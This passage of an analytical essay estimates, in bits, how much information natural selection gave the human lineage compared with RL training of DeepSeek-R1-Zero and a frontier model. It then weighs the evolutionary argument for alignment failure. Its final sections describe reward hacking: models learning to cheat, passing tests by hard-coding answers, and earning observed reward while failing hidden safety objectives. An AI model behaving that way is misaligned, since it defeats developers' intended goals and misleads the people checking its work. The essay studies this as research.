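The match is still imperfect because animals in a population have different genes, whereas a batch's attempts at a task usually come from the same weights and differ only by chance. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful text more likely in later attempts.

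A cruder comparison avoids the problem by counting trials. Hledík and colleagues note that the number of individuals evaluated can measure the resources used in artificial selection and in genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions to a problem). By that count, the human lineage had 2.5 billion trials and R1-Zero had 5.3 million.

### The totals

The table gives low, middle and high values in bits, in that order (own arithmetic).

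| Measure | Human lineage | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Estimated 2026 frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 4.5 billion / 6 billion / 12 billion | 1.3 trillion / 2.3 trillion / 11 trillion | 2 trillion / 3.4 trillion / 16 trillion |
| Delivered, as cost of selection | 38 million / 150 million / 3.6 billion | 350,000 / 1.8 million / 2.7 million | 83,000 / 42 million / 3 billion |
| Delivered, as outcome entropy | 1.1 billion / 1.4 billion / 29 billion | 430,000 / 2.5 million / 5.3 million | 100,000 / 59 million / 6 billion |
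| Retained | 3,400 / 140,000 / 2.3 million | 208 / 10,000 / 5.3 million | 208 / 240,000 / 6 billion |

**Capacity.** The middle figure for the genome counts one copy at two bits per letter, and the high figure counts both of a person's copies. The low figure allows for repetition in the sequence. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* reports that the best methods that don't use a reference genome compress a single copy by only about 25%. The three figures for the models assume 2, 3.4 and 16 bits per weight. Tan and colleagues measured a range of 2 to 3.4 bits for adapters, and 16 bits is a common size for storing a weight. R1-Zero has 671 billion weights, and the frontier model is assumed to have a trillion.

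The models have at least 100 times the capacity of the genome, and no plausible change to the inputs would make the genome's capacity larger. But capacity is a poor measure of what training added. Thinking Machines Lab remarks that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to represent updates from a megabit or gigabit of training data.

The training figures for delivered information assume pass rates of 1%, 10% and 50%. For the frontier run, the low case combines the 1% pass rate with 1.25 million episodes, the middle case 10% with 125 million, and the high case 50% with 6 billion.

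The human total is higher than R1-Zero's on both measures across the full range of estimates. The lowest human value is 14 times R1-Zero's highest when measured as cost of selection, and about 200 times when measured as outcome entropy. The human middle value is also higher than the frontier run's, by a factor of 3.6 for cost of selection and 24 for outcome entropy, but the ranges overlap on both measures (own arithmetic).

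**Retained information.** The human row shows the bits stored in adaptive changes. For training, nobody appears to have measured how much information a run of this size stores in the weights, so the middle values are extrapolated from the 208-bit adapter of Morris and colleagues. The 90,000 rewards used to train that adapter carried between 39,000 and 72,000 bits at pass rates of 76% to 91%, so it kept at most 0.3% to 0.5% of the information. Applying 0.4% to the other runs gives 10,000 bits for R1-Zero and 240,000 for the frontier run (own arithmetic).

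This is a weak basis for an estimate, because the percentage comes from one narrow skill in a much smaller model. The low value assumes that a single 208-bit change is enough for every task in the run. Even that is not a firm minimum, since Morris and colleagues gained about four percentage points by training a single 16-bit number. The high value assumes that the weights retain everything the rewards delivered, which is a mathematical limit and very unlikely in practice. The comparable limit for humans would be 35 million bits, the most that all 17.5 million letter changes on the human side could store.

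The ranges for retained information overlap too much to show which total is larger. At the middle values, the frontier run retains slightly more than the human lineage, and R1-Zero retains much less than either.

### Combining the uncertainties

Each total is a product of several uncertain inputs. Measuring the uncertainty in powers of ten (base-10 logarithms) turns the multiplication into addition. A factor of two counts as about 0.3, a factor of ten as 1 and a factor of 100 as 2. The table applies this to the human lineage's delivered information, measured as cost of selection (own arithmetic).

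| Input | Low | Middle | High | Powers of ten below middle | Powers of ten above middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | 190,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Average effective population size | 10,000 | 10,000 | 47,600 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Cost of selection per parent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Sum | | | | 0.60 | 1.38 |

The low value in the main table, 38 million, is 0.60 powers of ten below 150 million, and the high value, 3.6 billion, is 1.38 powers of ten above it. Both are calculated with every input at its extreme at the same time.

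That would be a coincidence if the errors are independent. The usual way to combine independent errors is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. This gives 0.49 powers of ten downwards and 0.97 upwards, for a narrower human range of 48 million to 1.4 billion bits. The same calculation for the frontier run, using compute, episode length and pass rate, gives 1.1 million to 2.1 billion bits (own arithmetic), which contains the entire human range.

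In the middle case, selection could have delivered 3.6 times as much information as the frontier run's rewards. Combining the errors in the same way as before gives a range for this ratio from about 1/17 to about 260 (own arithmetic). Several of the input ranges are guesses, so the resulting ranges are not confidence intervals. They also leave out the choice between theories of selection, because averaging two incompatible theories would produce a number that neither supports.

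### Which inputs matter most

The table ranks the inputs by how much each one changes the total it affects when it moves across its range and the others stay fixed (own arithmetic).

| Input | Range | Total affected | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward information kept by the weights | 208 bits to all of it | Frontier run, retained | 280,000 |
| Theory of selection | Classical rule to newer bound | Human, delivered | 20,000 |
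| Episode length | 20,000 to 10 million tokens | Frontier run, delivered | 500 |
| Adaptive fraction | 0.2% to 50% | Human, retained | 250 |
| Number of changes in functional DNA | 20,000 to 2.3 million | Human, retained | 115 |
| Cost of selection | 0.01 to 0.15 bits | Human, delivered | 15 |
| Pass rate | 1% to 50% | Both runs, delivered | 12 |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations | Frontier run, delivered | 10 |
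| Reward density | Pass-or-fail to 100 separate tests | Both runs, delivered | 7 |
| Effective population size | 10,000 to 47,600 on average | Human, delivered | 5 |
| Generations | 190,000 to 250,000 | Human, delivered | 1.3 |

**Theory of selection.** Other published limits fall between the classical rule and the newer bound. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* allows three bits per generation for parents with 16 children, which would be 750,000 bits over 250,000 generations (own arithmetic), less than half of R1-Zero's middle value. The stricter rules can't be relied on as upper limits, but they may be closer to the actual total if most adaptation came from a few strongly favoured variants.

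**Adaptive fraction.** The range is wider here than in the earlier estimates because of one paper. *Uncovering adaptive evolution in the human lineage* (Gayà-Vidal and Albà, 2014) compared protein changes on the human branch in 9,785 genes, about two per gene, with variants in living people. To exclude slightly harmful variants, it used only those whose newer version had a frequency of at least 60%. This gave an adaptive fraction of 0.2%, or about 40 adaptive changes across all the genes (own arithmetic). Including variants down to a frequency of 1% gave an impossible −36%.

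The 0.2% is probably too low as well. In 198 genes that had evolved unusually fast in humans, Gayà-Vidal and Albà estimated that 40% of the protein changes were adaptive. Even if those genes had only the average two changes each, they would contain about 160 adaptive changes, four times the number that 0.2% implies for the whole set (own arithmetic). The estimate for fast-evolving genes may be too high, because choosing genes with many changes also selects those that accumulated them by chance. *Natural Selection and Genetic Diversity in the Butterfly Heliconius melpomene* cites a human figure of 13% from a method that tries to correct for the distortion from harmful variants. That would give 2,600 adaptive changes among 20,000 (own arithmetic), close to the 3,400 in the low case.

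The high case's early effective population of 198,000 may be too large. *Genomic Relationships and Speciation Times of Human, Chimpanzee, and Gorilla* estimated the ancestral size at 65,000 ± 30,000. Using 65,000 would lower the number of effective lives from nearly five times the middle value to about twice, and the high ceiling from 3.6 billion to 1.6 billion bits (own arithmetic).

If the frontier run used more compute than the assumed 10²⁶ operations, its total would rise in proportion. Researchers disagree about how far compute budgets can grow. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. Developers were able to make such increases because they started from a very low base, but Ord expects further increases to become impractical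 soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

A developer has some control over the pass rate and the reward density. Choosing tasks near a 50% pass rate roughly doubles the entropy in the middle case, and graded rewards could add more. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number has a theoretical ceiling of 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Repeating questions has the opposite effect. If each answer to R1-Zero's 208,000 questions were one of about 1,000 equally likely numbers, each would hold about ten bits. The rewards could then deliver at most 2.1 million bits about the answers, slightly less than the middle value for entropy (own arithmetic).

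### What would reverse the order

Measured as cost of selection, the frontier run would deliver more information than the human lineage if its episodes were shorter. At a 10% pass rate, it would need about 450 million episodes. With 10²⁶ operations and 100 billion active weights, that means an average of 280,000 tokens per episode instead of one million (own arithmetic). *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes attempts of roughly this length as common. At 300,000 tokens, the two totals would be almost equal.

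If information is measured as outcome entropy, the frontier run would need about three billion episodes, which means an average of 41,000 tokens per episode. That length is possible for mathematics problems but not for long programming tasks.

A lower cost of selection would also change the order of the totals. The human total falls below the frontier run's middle value if the cost is less than 0.008 bits per parent, about a quarter of the figure assumed. The cost that went into new adaptation could well have been that low, since some selection only preserved existing DNA. The human total falls below R1-Zero's middle value if the cost is less than about 0.00035 bits per parent, or 1.2% of the assumed figure (own arithmetic). That would require nearly 99% of selection to have gone into preserving existing DNA, which the evidence doesn't exclude. R1-Zero's total is therefore securely lower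 only if the human total counts everything selection could deliver, including the preservation of existing DNA.

If the classical rule were right, the human ceiling would be 7,500 bits, and a training run would need only 23,000 attempts at a 10% pass rate to exceed it. R1-Zero's total would be more than 200 times that ceiling (own arithmetic).

Small changes in the estimates would reverse the order for retained information. The human lineage would have a larger total than the frontier run if 17% of the changes in functional DNA were adaptive instead of 10%, or if the model retained less than 0.24% of the reward information instead of 0.4%. R1-Zero would have a larger total than the human lineage if it retained more than 5.6% of its reward information (own arithmetic). Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but such an adapter could hold all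 5.3 million bits, so a successful test would not show how many of them the model needed.

### Other starting dates

The next table repeats the middle-case calculation for the split from gorillas, which *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates to a little over ten million years ago, and for the origin of the genus *Homo*. The calculation assumes that selection added adaptive changes at a constant rate (own arithmetic).

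| Starting point | Years ago | Generations | Delivered, as cost of selection | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split from gorillas | 10.5 million | 420,000 | 250 million bits | 240,000 bits |
| Split from chimpanzees | 6.5 million | 250,000 | 150 million bits | 140,000 bits |
| Genus *Homo* | 2.5 million | 90,000 | 54 million bits | 50,000 bits |

The count from *Homo* delivers only slightly more than the frontier run's 42 million bits. It is still 20 times R1-Zero's highest value.

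The figure for the gorilla split is probably too low, because it is based on a constant population of 10,000. If the ancestral population had an effective size of 198,000 for the first 170,000 generations, the ceiling would be 2.2 billion bits (own arithmetic). An earlier start therefore raises the ceiling mainly because it includes a period when the population was large.

*Genomic Relationships and Speciation Times of Human, Chimpanzee, and Gorilla* dated the human-chimpanzee split to only 4.1 million years ago, using 1.9 million letters of aligned DNA. That date would lower the middle ceiling to about 95 million bits (own arithmetic) but would not change the order of the middle values.

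### Rates per year and per step

The totals combine the number of parallel trials with how often the system updates. A generation is the closest equivalent of a training step, because each is one round of outcomes followed by one change to the system. The table uses the middle cases and measures delivered information as cost of selection. The frontier-run figures are based on an assumed 100 days and 3,500 steps (own arithmetic).

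| Rate in bits | Human lineage | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Estimated 2026 frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered per life or episode | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Delivered per generation or step | 600 | 170 | 12,000 |
| Delivered per year | 23 | 78 million | 150 million |
| Retained per generation or step | 0.6 | 1 | 70 |
| Retained per year | 0.02 | 440,000 | 880,000 |

R1-Zero's 198 hours of training delivered information at about three million times the yearly rate that the bound allows for human evolution. If training could have continued at that rate, it would have reached 150 million bits in about two years. In the middle case, the human genome retained one new adaptive bit every 46 years.

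Almost all of this advantage comes from R1-Zero's more frequent updates. A human generation takes about 26 years and an R1-Zero step took just over a minute, so R1-Zero updated 12 million times as often. Each of its updates delivered less than a third as much information as a human generation could, because a step had only 512 attempts, while a generation had 10,000 effective lives, each with two parents (own arithmetic).

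The frontier run gains twenty times as much information per step as human evolution does per generation, for two reasons (own arithmetic). Each step includes 36,000 attempts, 3.6 times the number of effective lives in a human generation, and each attempt delivers more than five times as much information as a life. If the run waited for every batch, it could take only 430 steps. The figure per step would then rise to nearly 100,000 bits, but the total and the yearly rate would stay the same.

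## What a difference in bits shows about behaviour and alignment

In the middle cases, the most information that selection could have delivered to the human lineage is within a factor of four of the most that rewards could deliver to the frontier run. The two processes may still have changed their starting points by different amounts, or shaped the results with different precision, because bits measure how unlikely a change would have been without the feedback, not how much it matters.

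A change that takes fewer bits can affect more of a model's behaviour. Choosing the first token of every answer takes about 16 bits and can affect everything that follows, while memorising an eight-digit number takes more than 26 bits and affects the answer to one question. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a four-billion-weight base model begin every answer with "Alright", the word its reinforcement-trained version always used. This raised its accuracy on 120 problems from the AIME competition from 10% to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the one from reinforcement learning.

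### Dependence on the starting point

If a base model does something with probability q and training makes it certain, the model's behaviour has moved by log₂(1/q) bits. Ten bits are enough to turn something the model does once in 1,000 attempts into something it does every time. Reaching the same final behaviour, a 90% pass rate, takes 0.5 bits from a starting pass rate of 50%, 5.5 bits from 1%, and 17.5 bits from one in a million (own arithmetic).

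The human total also depends on the genome that evolution started with. At the split, the ape genome could already build a body and a brain capable of learning. A mutation could alter that brain by changing when or where an existing gene was active. A few bits added to such a genome could therefore have large effects, as a small update to a pretrained model can. In one case, training 13 numbers improved a model's mathematics.

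### How a small genome can specify a capable learner

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing every connection in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, about 170,000 times the capacity of the human genome (own arithmetic). The roundworm *C. elegans* has room in its genome for such a list, because the connections among its 302 neurons take about 90,000 bits and its genome could hold 200 million. The human genome has to rely on rules for growing connections instead. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is short but can build a grid of any size.

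Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability short rules can hold. They gave each neuron in an artificial network a binary label, and a much smaller "genomic" network calculated the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels. In each round, the large network trained on a task for a while, the genomic network learned to approximate the resulting weights, and the large network started again from that approximation. After many rounds, the genomic network could generate a large network that performed well before any further training.

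A genomic network with about 2,000 numbers generated a network with 600,000 for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training of its own, the generated network was right 94% of the time, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. The method also worked for video games learned from reward. In *BeamRider*, starting performance was still excellent when the genomic network was about 3,500 times smaller than the one it generated.

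The compressed networks kept some information that was useful for other tasks. After a network had learned to classify photographs, a version compressed 92-fold was as good a starting point for learning to recognise house numbers as the uncompressed network. But when a network trained on digits went on to learn to recognise clothing, compression did not help and slightly slowed the learning.

The method differs greatly from evolution in that the genomic network learned from the large network's trained weights, whereas an animal's DNA does not record what the animal learned. The experiments therefore show that a capable network can have a short description, but not that natural selection could find it. They also show why the size of a genetic change is a poor guide to its effect on the brain. One number in the genomic network influences many connections, and one letter of DNA that guides development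 can do the same. The 140,000 bits in the middle case could therefore have reorganised much of the brain or very little.

### What culture adds

Humans also pass on language, skills and knowledge outside the genome. A plain-text article of roughly 3,000 words contains about 18 kilobytes, which is the middle estimate of all the information selection stored in the genome on the human lineage (own arithmetic).

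Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that culture accumulates information far faster than genes do. He assumes a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He calculates that if culture keeps one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The calculation treats one brain update as worth at least one generation of selection. Nobody has measured how the two compare, so the figure is only an illustration.

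*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading, particularly his claim that everything other animals learn is lost when they die. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, so the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have had some culture too. But it had far less culture than a base model gets from training on a large share of what people have written. A few bits of reward can draw on knowledge that wasn't available to a few bits of selection in an ancestral ape.

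### Whether few bits are a handicap

Ord argues in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that the small amount of information in rewards will limit what reinforcement learning can teach. A model can gain up to 16 bits per token from predicting text early in pretraining and about three later on, but at most one bit from a pass-or-fail reward for a whole attempt. Ord estimates that this reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

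Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has greatly improved models at mathematics and programming. He hypothesises that it teaches narrow skills in depth, while breadth comes from pretraining. He cites DeepMind's game-playing agents, for which training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. An agent with superhuman ability at Go could not play noughts and crosses. GPT-3 and GPT-4, in contrast, had abilities that surprised their developers. The game-playing agents are weak evidence for Ord's hypothesis because they had no broad base model to start from.

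*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that the bits are few but argues that they are highly relevant to the task. Most of the information in a text concerns details such as its exact wording, which have little to do with success at a task, whereas a reward concerns only success. The essay's main evidence is that ten training steps are often enough for a strong gain. With R1-Zero's 512 attempts per step, ten steps could deliver at most 5,120 bits (own arithmetic). But a model that already had the ability and needed only a small adjustment would also improve quickly, so speed alone does not show that each bit taught it much.

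The two essays agree on a good deal. Ord acknowledges that much of the information in internet text is worth little to users. The other essay also describes the gains as narrow, and says that rewards could not teach something as far from a model's starting point as language. They still disagree about how much the shortage of bits will matter as training grows. Measuring how far gains spread to tasks outside the training set would help settle this, but neither essay does so.

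### Existing abilities or new ones

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or mainly elicits ones the base model already has. One argument for elicitation is that a model gets no reward for a solution it never produces. Another is that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both can make many attempts at each problem. In tests by Zhang and colleagues that allowed only 16 attempts, the base model solved 30% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 40%.

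Zhang and colleagues then replaced the base model's tokens with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, much as Akgül and colleagues had done. Replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Using the base model's first choice at the same positions gave only 14.7%, so it mattered which tokens the trained model chose. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, which suggests that training had reduced the variety of solutions.

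The trained model supplied 4% of the tokens in the mixed answers, which averaged about 6,200 tokens, or some 250 tokens per answer (own arithmetic). Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not produce the same benefit. The trained model seems to have learned choices that depend on the problem, even if the base model could do most of the work that followed.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by making a model more reliable at the individual steps of a long solution. Suppose a problem has 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raised the success rate for each step to 99%, the model would solve the whole problem 74% of the time (own arithmetic). Part of the dispute is therefore about whether the base model,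 which could do each step but almost never all 30 together, already had the ability to solve the problem.

### The alignment argument from evolution

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. A well-known argument uses human evolution to predict that training will often fail to achieve this:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on copies of one's genes, either directly or by helping relatives.
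2. The humans it produced pursue other ends, such as love, friendship and good food, and many use contraception.
3. Training resembles natural selection, because both change a system according to its results without writing its goals directly.
4. A trained AI system may therefore pursue ends other than the one its training rewarded.

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the first two premises in *Thou Art Godshatter*, which says that evolution's focus on fitness "was not faithfully transmitted" to the brains it created. He and Nate Soares use the full argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* describes this argument as their main reason for expecting current alignment methods to fail.

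*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, gives two reasons to take the evolutionary precedent seriously. Human evolution is the only known case in which a process of this kind produced general intelligence. And the more capable a system becomes, the less likely it is to preserve anything it does not explicitly value. For example, a liking for sweet food helped our ancestors survive, but people can now satisfy it with ice cream. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky says that people could solve alignment given 100 years and unlimited retries, but that they are not on course to solve it in time.

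Critics have challenged each of the premises. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* denies that selection aims at fitness. A reply to that post concedes that calling fitness the objective is "somewhat sloppy shorthand" but still considers the analogy reasonable. This concession barely weakens the argument, which only requires that differences in fitness determined which genes spread.

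The second premise faces a stronger challenge. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that, measured by copies of their genes, humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that people who want to pass on their traits to their children are, in effect, trying to pass on their genes. Defenders can reply that the premise is about motives, and that this reproductive success may end when new technology lets people satisfy those motives in other ways. Still, the human record so far shows partial alignment, which is weak evidence for predicting complete failure.

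Most of the debate concerns the third premise. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, thinks evolution mainly shaped the brain's learning method and its built-in rewards. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that programmers write, learning during a lifetime to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. On this view, developers take the place of evolution and can choose the learning method and the rewards deliberately.

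Byrnes nevertheless accepts part of the conclusion. He says, answering a question from CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, that a model trained on a reward will not necessarily make maximising that reward its goal. He considers evolution a fair example of this but thinks other examples would serve as well.

Pope argues that the human case depended on an unusual arrangement in which a brain makes about a billion updates for each small change that selection makes to the genome, and selection cannot intervene while the brain is learning. To recreate this, a developer would have to build a separate learner inside the system, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer training process, and leave it unsupervised. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history does not make evolution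 irrelevant, since the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. This is a fair objection to Pope's strongest claim, but a precedent is weaker evidence when its main cause is missing from the new case.

*One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* separates two gaps that the argument tends to combine. Human values differ both from what would maximise the brain's rewards and from what would maximise genetic fitness. The post compares evolution to the whole field of machine-learning research, and lifetime learning to a training run. It predicts that the second gap will be much smaller for AI because developers, unlike evolution, can aim for particular values. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* proposes comparing training to breeding instead. A breeder chooses which traits to favour, watches the results and can change course.

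The AI company Mechanize makes the more general complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. This criticism is reasonable for predictions about far more capable systems, but researchers can test whether rewards produce the intended behaviour in today's models.

None of the three premises depends on a number of bits. Similar totals from selection and reward would not make the two processes more alike in the way the argument requires, because the information from selection went into a genome that builds a learner, while reward changes the network that acts.

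Bits help explain one difference between the cases. Ancestral apes had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to turn into a motive, whereas a base model already represents many human goals. If it represented a million, picking out one would take only about 20 bits (own arithmetic). The hard part would be finding rewards that distinguish the intended goal from similar ones.

### What the amount of feedback implies for control

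More bits per episode allow finer control only if developers decide what the bits convey. With n bits, a developer can select one of 2ⁿ possible results. The human lineage could have accumulated at most 150 million bits, but nobody chose what to select for.

Richer feedback can also cause unwanted changes. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *RL's Razor* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on written solutions made models lose more of their earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did.

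Feedback with few bits does not necessarily leave the base model's dispositions mostly intact. *RL's Razor* did find that reinforcement learning matched supervised training on a new task with a smaller KL divergence from the base model, and that this divergence predicted how much the model forgot. But *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* both attribute the result to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current attempts, so the number of bits was probably not the reason. *Retaining by Doing* found that supervised training also caused much less forgetting when its examples came from recent versions of the model.

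*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) casts doubt on even this explanation. It reports experiments on distillation, in which one model learns to match another's token probabilities. How much the learning model forgot depended mostly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At the same learning rate, training on text from another source caused slightly less forgetting than training on the model's own text in nearly every comparison.

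A few bits of feedback can also change a disposition drastically. Ten bits could turn a model that cheats once in 1,000 attempts into one that always cheats. Even random rewards greatly improved one model's arithmetic. The dispositions that survive may not be good ones. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which cheating in 1% of the supervised training examples led to severe reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developers did not intend) during later reinforcement learning.

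The number of bits also says nothing about whether the reward specifies the right goal. Suppose the developers' intended goal, T, affects training only through the reward rule, R. If G stands for all the updates to the weights, the data processing inequality gives

I(G; T) ≤ I(R; T)

More detailed feedback can therefore teach the model more about the reward rule, but no more about the intended goal than the rule contains. A reward that counts how many of 100 tests a program passes can deliver more bits than a pass-or-fail reward. But a program that solves the problem and one that has the tests' answers written into it both score 100, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the first.

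*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this kind of mismatch in text versions of simple grid-based environments. Each environment gave the model an observed reward and used a hidden reward to measure whether it met a safety objective. In several environments, leading models earned high observed rewards but failed on the hidden ones, even without training on these tasks.

Neither reinforcement learning nor finer credit assignment, which identifies more precisely which actions earned the reward, fixed the problem in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. This supports the view that more detailed feedback cannot make up for the wrong reward, although the study gives a slightly different explanation. The models found a rewarding strategy early and stuck to it before they had tried the safe one. In some environments, the observed reward might therefore have favoured the safe strategy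 if the models had found it.

A limit on how much a system can store may still influence which of several equally rewarded strategies it learns. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah with a reward for moving forward. Ordinary networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide along on their backs, which earned about as much as running. Networks generated from a description about five times smaller ran normally, and they adapted faster when gravity increased by 50%. Both kinds of network were trained with the same reward, but running was simpler and easier to compress. Running was also what the researchers wanted, but the most compressible strategy will not always be the desired one.
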